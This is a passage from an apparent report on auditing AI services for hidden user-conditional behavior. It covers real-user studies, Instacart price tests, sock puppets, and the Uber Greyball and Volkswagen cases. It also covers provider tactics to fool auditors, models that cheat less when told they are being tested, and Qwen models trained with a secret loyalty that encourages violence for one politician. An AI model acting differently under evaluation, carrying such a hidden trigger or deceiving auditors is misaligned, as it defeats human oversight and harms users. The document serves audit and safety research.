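An auditor can get around the limits of artificial accounts by asking real users to send the prompts. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, did this with 800 users of ChatGPT or Google's chatbot Gemini. They wanted to know whether testing a model through its API, one question at a time and with no history, predicts what people see in the app. They weren't looking for discrimination, but an audit for hidden user-conditional behavior could use much the same method and would face the same difficulties.

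### How the 800 users took part

The team recruited 400 users of each chatbot through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and paid them $12 an hour. All lived in the United States, and Black women, Black men, white women and white men each made up a quarter of the group.

Participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted each of 13 questions into a new chat, and copied the answers into a survey. ChatGPT users followed a link that selected GPT-4o mini, and Gemini users used Gemini 2.0 Flash.

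Nine of the questions asked for five recommendations each, such as movies, credit cards or neighborhoods in California. Two came from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and two from ETHICS, which asks whether an action is morally acceptable. The team picked these four test questions because the models already gave varying answers to them, so the results can't show how often answers to test questions vary in general.

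Pilot tests showed that people gave up on longer surveys. Even with 13 questions, only 800 of the 1,606 people who started the survey finished it. Wang and colleagues learned from follow-up feedback that some didn't want to create or log in to an account, and others got tired of waiting for slow answers. If people with sensitive chat histories were more likely to leave, the study lost some of the accounts that held the most information for a model to use in personalizing its answers.

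The team also had to trust participants to copy the answers correctly. As a check, it asked ChatGPT users for public links to three of their chats and opened 50 of the links. Fifteen didn't work and three led to a different question. Of the other 32, 27 contained a correct response to the right question, four included earlier conversation that shouldn't have been there, and one had the wrong content.

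### How much the answers differed

For comparison, the team sent the same questions through the API. It also simulated users in three ways, by adding one of the following to the question:

- a random conversation from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations
- a WildChat conversation on a subject close to the question
- an invented profile, such as a retired person with eight grandchildren

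On all nine questions, real users got more varied recommendations than the API gave. When asked to suggest companies the user might like, the API versions named Tesla 93 percent of the time and Patagonia 91 percent, compared with 35 and 37 percent in users' own accounts. On one of the MMLU questions, real users between them got all four possible answers, including some the API never gave. Invented profiles came closest to reproducing this variety, and often produced more of it than real accounts did.

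The team then had ten simulated users ask 514 MMLU questions. Their scores varied by about as much as the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. With conversation histories added, on 23 percent of the questions GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer that it hadn't given in ten ordinary runs. Ten more ordinary runs would also have produced a few new answers, so the histories didn't cause all of these.

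These results show that API tests are a poor guide to what people see in the app, but they don't show that personalization is the whole reason. Each person asked each question only once, so the study can't measure how much one user's answers vary by chance. The apps also add their own system prompts, which could change the answers for everybody. The study compared real accounts with the API and with simulated users, but not with blank accounts in the same apps. That comparison would have separated the effect of the app from that of the user.

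Some evidence suggests that the app itself affects the answers. *Personalization in Practice*, by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, analyzes what appear to be the same 800 users' answers. Through the API, Gemini recommended dating apps for queer people 39 percent of the time without knowing anything about the user. In the Gemini app, only 8 of 72 queer users (11 percent) got such a recommendation. Personalization should have raised the rate for these users, so something else about the app probably lowered it.

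### Why memory looks like discrimination

Stored memory is information about a user that a service keeps between chats and uses to answer new requests. At the time of the study, ChatGPT kept a list of facts from earlier conversations, while Gemini used the user's Google search history.

Suppose the programmer with the unsafe database code once told ChatGPT that she was a beginner who wanted the shortest possible examples. ChatGPT saved this, and the model now leaves out the code that checks user input. If an auditor's Brazilian volunteers include more beginners than the German ones, the Brazilians will get less secure code on average, even if the service ignores their country. The memory is a confounder, something that differs between the groups and also affects the result.

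Wang, Beeghly and colleagues compared the answers that men and women received, and those that Black and white users received. They tested for differences by shuffling people between the groups, much as a model equality test shuffles accounts. Most differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But both ChatGPT and Gemini suggested different haircuts to men and women, and Gemini also suggested different credit cards and neighborhoods. Preliminary evidence suggested that men got cards with slightly higher fees and neighborhoods with slightly higher incomes.

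US law restricts advertising for credit and housing that targets people by gender, so the finding could matter legally. But it doesn't show that Gemini used gender. Men and women may search for different things, and a system that looked only at search history could produce the same gap. An auditor may still want to report the gap, since the effect on users would be the same, but as a difference between groups rather than a hidden rule about gender.

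Auditors can't easily check what a service stores about its users. Of the 400 ChatGPT users, 238 had something in memory, and only 78 of them agreed to share it, even though the team offered half the participants an extra 40 cents. The shared memories included health problems and illegal drug use. More than half of the people with stored memories hadn't known the feature existed, so asking volunteers what their chatbot has stored wouldn't help much.

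Asking the chatbot doesn't work well either. When users had entered their name in ChatGPT's settings, the chatbot denied having it 39 percent of the time. When they hadn't, it gave a name 24 percent of the time, and 15 of those 36 names were wrong. These errors are a reason to be cautious about any printout in which a model describes the information it has about a user, like the one Willison obtained.

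One way to deal with memory is to treat it as part of the input. If m is the stored memory, the service applies no further condition when, for all users u and v,

P(y | x, m, u) = P(y | x, m, v).

To test this, an auditor could copy a volunteer's memories into a new account and see whether its answers become like the volunteer's. If they do, memory explains the difference. If they don't, the service may be using something else, though the visible list of memories may also be incomplete.

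This test misses differences in treatment that depend on the contents of the memory. If the memory records that the user lives in Tibet, and the model writes worse code for people in Tibet, both accounts will get the worse code and the equation will hold. To detect this, the auditor would also have to change "Tibet" to another place in one copy of the memory and compare again, as in a matched-pair probe.

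Switching memory off is simpler, but the auditor then tests a setup that many customers don't use, and OpenAI says some context may still shape ChatGPT's answers.

Testing with real accounts can also correct the opposite error, where a probe finds discrimination that users rarely encounter. When Wang, Beeghly and colleagues added "Keep in mind that I am Black" to a request for movies through the API, GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* every time. When they wrote "White" instead, it recommended the film 6 percent of the time. Only one of the 400 real ChatGPT users, half of whom were Black, got that recommendation.

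### The Instacart price test

Volunteers get clearer results when they compare prices. In *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative describes a test of Instacart, an American grocery delivery service, that it ran with Consumer Reports and the media organization More Perfect Union. In September 2025, shoppers joined video calls and filled their online carts with the same 18 to 20 items from the same store at the same time. They took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying.

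Of the 437 people who took part, many submitted incomplete screenshots, chose the wrong size or picked the wrong store. The researchers could use 193 submissions, covering two Target stores and three Safeways.

About 74 percent of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. The totals for the same cart varied by about 7 percent on average. At a Safeway in Seattle, some shoppers saw a total of $114.34 and others $119.85 or $123.93.

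The researchers needed only one screenshot from each person to show this, rather than dozens, because a price, unlike a chatbot's answer, doesn't change at random each time someone checks it.

The researchers chose in-store pickup or entered the store's own address, so that delivery distance couldn't affect the prices. For one test, 14 of the participants with usable data sat together in a conference room about a mile from the store. Their results looked the same as those from the video calls, which suggests that the shoppers' physical location wasn't the cause.

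The researchers checked whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart could explain who paid more. The differences were small and not statistically significant. The check on past use left out the Safeway tests, where the researchers hadn't asked about it. This fits Instacart's explanation that it assigned customers to price groups at random, by product category and location, without using personal data. One shopper had the lowest total but the highest prices for peanut butter and carrots, which also fits that explanation.

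Comparing two halves of the 193 shoppers would give an 80 percent chance of detecting an average gap of about 1 percent in their totals. This estimate assumes that totals at other stores varied as much as those at the Target in North Canton, Ohio, where the published shares of shoppers at each price imply a standard deviation of about 2.5 percent. Large price differences by race or gender are therefore unlikely, but small ones are possible, particularly for groups with few shoppers in the test. The researchers also couldn't check traits they hadn't asked about, and Instacart's own website advertised tools for targeting offers at new customers or people who live near a competing store.

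Even random price groups are user-conditional behavior if each shopper stays in the same one. To find out whether the groups depend on who the shopper is, an auditor could ask each volunteer to open a second account. If the company assigns each account to a group at random, the second account's group should be unrelated to the first's. If both accounts are usually in the same group, the company is probably recognizing the person, their device or their connection.

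The groups published their findings on December 9, 2025, and Instacart ended the tests on December 22, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. The company promised that families shopping for the same items at the same store and time would now see the same prices. Instacart still offers personalized coupons, so two families can pay different amounts.

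Regulators then asked for information that no shopper could get. In January 2026, the New York Attorney General requested details of Instacart's pricing agreements with 14 retailers and brands. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) reports that in October the Federal Trade Commission ordered Instacart and eight other companies to document the data, tools and procedures they use to set prices. Each company has 45 days to reply, and the commission can ask a court to enforce the order.

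### Sock puppets run by AI agents

A sock puppet is an artificial account built to look like a particular kind of user. Older ones follow a fixed script, such as watching every video on a list, which isn't how people behave. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) let a language model decide what each account does. They ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X for 24 days, starting on the day of the 2024 US presidential election.

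The team wrote 14 personas, drawing each one's age, gender, race, education and city from population statistics and its political type from a Pew Research Center survey. For every post shown to an account, GPT-4o read the persona and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

The team ran 80 accounts with each persona and divided them at random into four groups of 20. One group matched the persona. In each of the others, the team changed one detail that X could see or guess (the birth date, the gender suggested by the display name, or the location suggested by the IP address) but gave GPT-4o the same persona. An account could therefore look 65 to X while behaving exactly like one that looked 30. A study of human volunteers can't separate age from behavior this way, because older people also tend to read and like different things.

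Across all personas, changing the age, gender or location had little consistent effect on what X's recommended feed added to the accounts' ordinary feed. The team measured six properties of the posts, such as whether they were toxic or political. Two of the 18 average effects were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and neither remained so after correction for multiple comparisons.

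For individual personas, though, 26 of 252 effects passed the threshold, about twice as many as chance would produce. For each of the six properties, a joint test rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero. The same change seems to have pushed content in opposite directions for different kinds of user, so the effects canceled out in the average. An audit that compared only the averages for two countries could miss a similar pattern.

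GPT-4o may not behave much like a real user, but all the accounts with one persona share any unrealistic habits, so a difference between them must come from the changed detail or from chance. A more serious limit is that every account was new, and X may rely more on a stated age when it has little other information about a user.

Morosini and colleagues consider sock puppets cheaper to scale than studies with people. Paying 800 participants $12 each for an hour's work would cost $9,600, and an auditor who wanted to repeat the test next month would have to pay again. But sock puppets need a lot of upkeep. The team had to supply email inboxes and IP addresses in the right places, imitate human pauses, and write software to recover accounts that X had locked. Eight planned sessions a day for each account would total about 215,000, but the accounts recorded only around one post per planned session,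 so many sessions probably failed or ended early.

Agents could also hold weeks of conversation with a chatbot, though this experiment did not include one. Each account would then have a stored memory that the auditor had written and could assign at random.

### Choosing between the three kinds of tester

Paid mystery shoppers are a middle option between volunteers and sock puppets. They use a service as ordinary customers without revealing that they are testing it. They can open a new account with their own name, phone number and payment card, then follow the auditor's script.

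| | Volunteers using their own accounts | Paid shoppers with new accounts | Sock puppets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account history | Real | None at first | Whatever the auditor creates |
| Name, phone and card | Real | Real | Invented or borrowed |
| What the auditor can assign at random | Prompts, timing, and sometimes connection and device | The same, plus the subscription plan and settings | Almost everything, including stated age and name |
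| Main weakness | Groups differ in many ways besides the one under test | The service may treat new customers differently | The service may detect or block them |

Studies often mix these types. Wang and colleagues paid participants but used the participants' existing accounts, and some of the Instacart volunteers had to open an account on the day of the test.

Which type to use depends on which condition the auditor suspects. If the service might react to a long history, the auditor needs real accounts, because only they have one. If it might react to a payment card issued in Brazil, the auditor needs shoppers in Brazil. Sock puppets are best for finding out which of several visible details causes a difference. With any of these types, very rare conditions would still take thousands of accounts to find, and a company that recognizes the testers can give them special treatment.

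### Separating account, location and device

A Brazilian customer usually has a Brazilian account, a Brazilian IP address and a computer set to Brazilian time. If she gets worse code than a German customer, any one of these or a combination could be the cause. Tests that change only one at a time can miss an effect that depends on a combination.

Suppose a service writes less secure code only when a Brazilian account connects from Brazil. The table shows the share of answers with no security flaws.

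| | Connection from Germany | Connection from Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| German account | 50% | 50% |
| Brazilian account | 50% | 40% |

An auditor who starts with a German account in Germany finds nothing by changing only the connection or only the account. The difference appears when both change, so the auditor needs a crossed design that tests every combination. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón et al., 2026) recommends this design for identity cues in text, because two cues together can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects.

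The extra effect of a combination is called an interaction. Here it is the effect of connecting from Brazil on Brazilian accounts, minus its effect on German accounts:

(40 − 50) − (50 − 50) = −10 percentage points.

There are eight combinations if we add the device, meaning a computer with its own time zone, language and browser data. The device should be treated separately because client software can read these settings, as Claude Code did with the time zone.

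An auditor could run the test with ten paid shoppers, five who open accounts in Brazil and five in Germany. With their permission, the auditor uses each account through connections and computers in both countries. Each account goes through the four combinations of connection and computer in random order. It stays on each one for a few days, because jumping between continents within minutes would probably set off a security check.

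To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the interaction in the example, the auditor needs about 390 answers for each of the eight combinations, or roughly 3,100 in total. Comparing only the two extreme cases, all Brazilian and all German, would take about 770 answers but wouldn't show which factor was responsible. Both figures assume that accounts from the same country get the same treatment. If their treatment varies, the audit would need more accounts.

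The design gives stronger evidence about location and device than about the account itself. Every account connects from both countries, so the auditor can compare each one with itself. With ten accounts, there are 1,024 ways to swap the two location labels within accounts, so the p-value can be as low as about 0.002. But each account is permanently Brazilian or German, so the p-value for that factor still can't go below 0.008, the limit for five accounts per country.

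To test the effect of history as well, the auditor could recruit people who have used the service for years and ask each to open a second, blank account. Comparing a person's two accounts on the same computer and connection shows the effect of the old account's history, mixed with any effect of the second account being new. Because there are eight combinations and several ways to score code, the auditor should also decide in advance which measurements count.

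### Terms of service, identity checks and the law

Testing a service with false identities or automated accounts can break its terms. Morosini and colleagues worked with a law clinic. To limit the effect on other users, their agents read and reacted to posts but never wrote any. They cite the American case *Sandvig v. Barr* as having allowed researchers to violate terms of service for research.

That overstates the protection. In the opinion they link to, a federal district court concluded in 2020 that breaking a website's terms is not by itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a company can still close a researcher's accounts or sue for breach of contract. A researcher in another country would need advice on that country's law.

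Volunteers who paste questions into their own accounts face much less legal risk because they need neither a false identity nor automation, but they give up privacy. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues did not publish the chatbots' full answers to the recommendation questions because many contained personal details that they couldn't reliably remove. Other researchers can check the lists of recommendations but not the original text.

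Identity checks limit what sock puppets can test. An invented security researcher can't honestly pass the verification for OpenAI's less restricted cybersecurity tools. An auditor who wants to know whether verified users in two countries get the same help has to recruit real users.

Large numbers of artificial accounts also look like abuse to a provider's security staff. A research team that opens a thousand accounts through rented IP addresses and sends the same coding questions from each would resemble the companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude through fraudulent accounts. If the provider suspends a larger share of the accounts in one country than in another, the rest may no longer be comparable, so auditors should report how many accounts they lost in each group. Morosini and colleagues checked and found no evidence that their groups lost accounts at different rates.

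A researcher who asked the provider for permission would probably have to say which accounts belong to the test. A provider could avoid this by publishing a safe harbor, a standing promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow certain rules. Researchers could then register the audit with an independent body and reveal the accounts only after collecting the answers.

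## When the inspector is treated differently: Uber's Greyball and Volkswagen's emissions software

Auditors keep their test accounts secret because a provider that recognizes these accounts can treat them better than its customers' accounts. For years, Uber gave city officials a false version of its ride-hailing app, and Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognized official emissions tests.

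### Uber's Greyball

In late 2014, Uber was operating in Portland, Oregon, without the city's permission. Erich England, a city inspector, and his colleagues tried to collect evidence by ordering cars while posing as ordinary riders. According to the New York Times report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, some of the cars on their screens didn't exist, and the real drivers they booked soon canceled. Uber had used data from the app and other sources to identify them as officials. Fortune (2017) adds that Uber tagged such accounts with the word "Greyball" and a string of numbers, and that it could also pick out likely officials in Paris, Boston and Las Vegas.

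Drivers often cancel rides, so inspectors had little evidence from their own experience that they were being treated differently. The newspaper revealed the program on March 3, 2017, using accounts and documents from four current and former employees. They traced it back to at least 2014, so it had run for more than two years.

Uber defended Greyball as a way to refuse rides to people who broke its terms, including officials running stings and people who might attack drivers. Within a week, it prohibited using the tool against local regulators but said the change would take time (DW, *Uber bans secret deception tool*, 2017). Federal prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, which has produced no public charges over Greyball.

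### Volkswagen's defeat device

Regulators test a car's emissions in a laboratory, where its wheels turn on rollers while it follows a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software looked for signs of this procedure. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reports that it checked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure. During a test, the software switched the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* lists affected models from as early as 2009, so the software's check for a test stayed hidden for about six years.

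The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spot-checked only a few dozen cars a year in its own laboratory, and testing more cars the same way would not have helped. The evidence came from researchers at West Virginia University, whom a nonprofit group had hired to test two Volkswagens and a BMW. They put portable instruments in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so the instruments or the roads were unlikely to be to blame. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* notes that the excess appeared with two different technologies for removing nitrogen oxides, so one faulty design couldn't explain it.

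The road tests, published in 2014, showed a discrepancy but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a repair that barely helped. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, from California's air regulator, CARB, describes how Volkswagen admitted the real cause in September 2015, after CARB and the EPA had demanded an explanation and were refusing to approve its 2016 diesels for sale. In 2017, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. An earlier settlement had committed it to spend up to $14.7 billion, mostly on buying back cars and compensating their owners.

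### What a clean audit is worth

Uber's Greyball treated people differently depending on who they were, so it was user-conditional in the strict sense. Volkswagen's software responded to the test, so any owner who put a car through the official procedure would have got a clean result. An AI provider could use either approach, by recognizing an auditor's account or the auditor's questions.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation of a similar case involving Meta's public ad library. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what they turned up. As a result, the regulators saw fewer scam ads than they would have found with other searches.

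If a provider recognizes every tester, a clean audit is equally likely whether or not it mistreats its customers, so the result is no evidence about them. Often an auditor can't be sure either way. Let r be the chance that the provider recognizes the audit, and d the chance that an unrecognized audit would find the hidden condition. Then

P(clean result | hidden condition) = 1 − (1 − r)d.

Suppose an audit that goes unrecognized has a 95 percent chance, d, of catching a dishonest provider. If there is no chance of recognition, a dishonest provider gets a clean result 5 percent of the time. A clean result is then 20 times as likely from an honest provider as from a dishonest one, assuming the audit never raises false alarms. If the chance of recognition, r, is one half, the ratio drops to 1.9. Sending more questions raises d but doesn't lower r, and may raise it.

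### The bouncer problem

A provider can also mislead users about the reasons for its decisions without recognizing inspectors. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares an online service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin color but blames their white shoes. A rejected visitor can confirm that his shoes are white, but not that the bouncer rejects everyone with white shoes.

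The paper proves that a user with one decision and one explanation can never expose this kind of lie. The provider makes the decision with its real, discriminatory model. It then builds a second model that ignores the forbidden characteristics but gives this user the same decision, and uses that model to explain the decision. A suitable second model always exists because it has to match the real one in only one case. The proof assumes yes-or-no decisions and a user who can check only their own case.

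Two people can do better than one by comparing the decisions they get. If they are alike in every respect the provider may consider but get different decisions, the provider must be using something forbidden. Le Merrer and Trédan call such people an "incoherent pair", and testers look for them with matched-pair probes. Finding one pair is proof if the service always gives the same answer to the same input, but chatbots don't always do that. To prove that no such pair exists, a tester would have to try every possible input.

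To see how rare these pairs are, the researchers trained 30 small neural networks on the records of 1,000 German bank customers and then swapped details between real profiles. Swapping employment, age, foreign status and a combined sex and marital status field together changed the credit decision 4.25 percent of the time. Swapping only the sex and marital status field changed it 0.27 percent of the time. A tester would need about 107 pairs in the first case and 1,704 in the second to be 99 percent sure of finding a mismatch. The researchers give 160 and 2,555, but those counts correspond to 99.9 percent.

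All of this assumes that the bouncer treats testers like other visitors. If he recognizes them and lets them all in, they will never find an incoherent pair.

### Changing the model after the audit

In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues consider a provider that answers truthfully during an audit and changes its model afterward. They assume the provider must keep giving the same answers to the audited questions, since the auditor could ask them again. It can change its other answers as far as its type of model allows.

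Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups. An auditor checks ten from each, and the lender accepts five of each ten. It could then accept the other 90 in the first group and reject the other 90 in the second, for acceptance rates of 95 and 5 percent. It could also do the reverse. The gap between the groups can therefore end up anywhere from −0.9 to +0.9, a range of 1.8. In general,

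range = 2 − (share of first group audited + share of second group audited).

The formula doesn't depend on which applicants the auditor picks. If a model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, no way of choosing questions works better than random sampling.

This is a worst case, because a lender that wants its loans repaid wouldn't accept everyone in one group. The proof also covers only yes-or-no decisions on a finite list of inputs. A chatbot's possible inputs are practically unlimited, so an audit tests almost none of them and can rule out almost nothing by this method.

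### False answers during the audit

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, drop the assumption that the provider answers truthfully. The provider receives all the audit questions at once, knows where they came from and can reply however it likes. To defend against this, the auditor uses questions with known correct answers.

Suppose a social network's filter wrongly removes more posts by one group than by others, and an auditor tests it on 100 posts. To look fair, the company reverses some of the filter's decisions, but some of those decisions were correct, so reversing them adds errors. If the auditor tolerates 15 errors and the reversals raise the total to 20, the company looks dishonest.

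The paper proves that this defense fails if the provider knows what the auditor will accept as plausible, because the provider can then choose replies that are both fair and plausible. Auditors therefore shouldn't rely on public test sets, and private ones help only partly. In experiments with census records and photos of celebrities, a provider could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Enlarging the audit from 100 to 5,000 examples eliminated the hidden gap in only one of the four cases shown, recognizing smiles. Good models make few mistakes on that task, so the auditor could set a strict limit.

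The defense would be especially weak in an audit of code security. It works when the provider has to give wrong answers to look fair. Under the paper's assumptions, the chance of detection is zero if the auditor's reference answers show no gap between the groups, and they would show none here because secure code is the right answer for everyone. A provider that wrote secure code for auditors and insecure code for Brazilian customers would look both fair and accurate.

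### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

A provider may need to falsify very few answers. Suppose the auditor allows a gap of 10 percentage points between two groups and the true gap is 11. With 200 people from each group, changing one answer moves the gap by half a point, so two false answers out of 400 are enough to pass.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose a way to make this harder. The provider first answers a much longer list of questions, say 2,000, and commits to its answers. The auditor then reads a random 400 using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up database entries without the owner learning which ones. The provider no longer knows which answers the auditor will check, so it has to falsify many more to be confident of passing. In this example, the paper's formula gives 220 falsified answers for a 95 percent chance of passing.

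The auditor also includes a few "canaries", which are questions whose answers to ordinary customers the auditor already knows. If the provider falsifies m of its n answers, and each of the k canaries has a probability q of escaping its notice, the auditor catches it with probability

1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ.

With five canaries and q at 0.8, the auditor has a 2 percent chance of catching two false answers among 400, and a 37 percent chance of catching 220 among 2,000. The improvement is probably smaller, because the formula gives a number of false answers that is enough to pass, not the minimum. If the provider accepts about half of each group, a standard approximation suggests that about 84 false answers would be enough to pass, which would reduce the auditor's chance to 16 percent.

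In calculations based on three real datasets, the method often roughly doubled the chance of detection. For the dataset with the smallest gap and the most unequal groups, detection remained very unlikely even with 50 canaries. The provider still knows that an audit is taking place, so it could answer the whole list with a better-behaved model, which only the canaries could expose.

### When the model itself recognizes a test

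An AI model can also detect signs of a test in the text it reads, without anyone at the company programming it to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed it in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated safety assessment, especially when the scenario was strange.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding from November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The two models did about equally well on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mowshowitz doesn't find this reassuring, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

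Counting how often a model writes that it is being tested can also mislead, because the model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Forkast reports that the testing organization Apollo Research found such statements in 16 percent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of tests or might just mention them less.

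A better test is whether the model behaves differently when told it is being evaluated. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But the method is a matched-pair probe in which the identity cue signals that the user is an inspector, and anyone with black-box access can use it.

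A provider's software can recognize auditors by their payment cards or IP addresses, while a model usually has only the text to go on. A model that reacts to test-like text will do so for everyone, including customers whose requests resemble a test. It may also do so against its developer's wishes. Anthropic called Sonnet 4.5's behavior an "urgent sign" that it needed more realistic test scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that seeing no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

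### Making auditors harder to recognize

Realistic prompts help against both kinds of recognition. The West Virginia researchers succeeded because they took the cars out of the laboratory. An AI auditor can similarly use requests that resemble normal traffic, as the rank-based uniformity test does. This works well for common tasks such as looking up a customer in a database. It works less well for rare topics, where even one request may stand out, and it fails if the provider recognizes the account.

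Auditors can also use testers whom the provider doesn't know, but the provider may still identify them, as Uber did with Portland inspectors posing as ordinary riders. Using more testers helps if the provider has to recognize each one separately. Even if it has a 90 percent chance of recognizing each tester, there is an 88 percent chance that it misses at least one of 20. But if all 20 paste the same questions in the same week, the provider may recognize them all at once. Varying the questions and dates makes this less likely but makes the answers harder to compare.

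An auditor can test for special treatment by opening some accounts in its own name and others undercover, sending the same requests from both groups, and running a model equality test on the answers. If the declared accounts get better answers, the provider is probably favoring inspectors. The same comparison, between a known test and ordinary use, exposed Volkswagen. But if the provider has also recognized the undercover accounts, the two groups' answers will look alike.

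### Comparing with customers' saved answers

A provider can't change answers that customers have already saved on their own computers. An auditor could collect recent coding requests and answers from programmers in one country, send the same requests from its own account, and compare how often the code in each set is secure. The saved answers would serve the same purpose as the canaries. The auditor would still need hundreds of answers in each set to detect a modest difference.

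This evidence has problems. The provider may have updated the model since the customer's request, and the customer's chat history may have affected the answer. Companies may refuse to share confidential code, and someone with a grudge could edit an answer before handing it over. The auditor can reduce these problems by using answers only a few days old, choosing requests that began a new chat, and asking volunteers to install a program that records answers automatically. The provider would then have to decide how to treat each customer without knowing whose answers an auditor will later see.

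### Insiders

Employees exposed Greyball, and a Volkswagen employee helped expose the emissions software. The university's measurements had shown that something was wrong with the cars, but not what. In August 2015, according to the facts Volkswagen accepted in its plea agreement, an employee disobeyed supervisors and told California regulators that the cars treated emissions differently on the rollers than on the road.

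Insiders can also explain choices that leave no trace in the software, such as why a company picked one of several trained models. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) considers developers who manipulate that choice instead of editing a model. An auditor who got the code and training data and retrained the chosen model would still find nothing wrong.

Legal protection makes it easier for insiders to speak, but it may not cover hidden user-conditional behavior. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, protects certain employees of large AI developers, mainly when they report catastrophic risks. A model that writes slightly less secure code for customers in one country might not qualify as a catastrophic risk. Auditors also can't treat silence as evidence of good behavior, since insiders at Uber kept quiet about Greyball for more than two years. If a model has learned on its own to recognize tests,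 there may be no insider who knows about it.

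## Triggers inside the weights: models trained with a narrow secret loyalty

A company can also train user-conditional behavior into the model's weights, without writing it in any code or prompt. Every user would get the same weights, so proving that the provider runs one model for everyone would not rule this out. Any bias in the code DeepSeek-R1 wrote came from its weights, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone put it there deliberately. To learn what an audit can catch, researchers therefore train such behavior into a model on purpose and then look for it.

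### A model that favors one politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, to secretly favor one politician, whom they call A. The versions have 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters (individual weights). If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help A, the model encouraged violence or sabotage. With other users it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

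A test conversation counted as an activation if the model encouraged extreme action in A's favor at any point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the classifying and agreed with a person's labels on 45 of 50 conversations. All five errors were false alarms, so the true rates are probably a little lower than these:

| Test conversation | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme user who wants to help A | 70.0% | 69.5% | 70.0% |
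| About A, but without that condition | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Extreme user who wants to help another politician | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The trained models gave almost the same next-word probabilities as the originals on everyday conversations, so a model equality test with ordinary prompts would have had little to detect.

### What auditors found at each level of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of getting the models to reveal the loyalty:

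- They asked about it directly.
- They wrote the opening words of the model's answer, leading toward a confession.
- They did the same in a fake private scratchpad.
- They removed the chat format, so that the model simply continued a piece of text.
- They let the model write both sides of the conversation.

All but the first require control over parts of the prompt that a chat app doesn't normally let its users edit.

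The researchers repeated the tests at five levels of knowledge, with 150 answers per model at each level. A person checked every answer that the automated judge flagged. The table shows the share of answers that revealed the loyalty.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2. They can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
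| 3. Level 2, plus what activates this one | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4. Level 2, plus the politician's name | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5. All of the above | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The best single result was 33 percent, from directly questioning the largest model at level 5. The untrained models never produced a confirmed confession at any level.

Auditors at level 3 found nothing even though they knew which kind of user to imitate, because an auditor who plays an extremist devoted to the wrong politician gets the same refusal that a normal model would give.

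The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor that plays a user in longer conversations. Its scores didn't reliably separate trained from untrained models at levels 1 to 4. At level 5, the loyal behavior appeared in 40 to 50 percent of conversations with the three trained models. But the untrained 1.5-billion model gave similar answers in 70 percent of its conversations, so an auditor could easily mistake a model that is bad at refusing for a loyal one.

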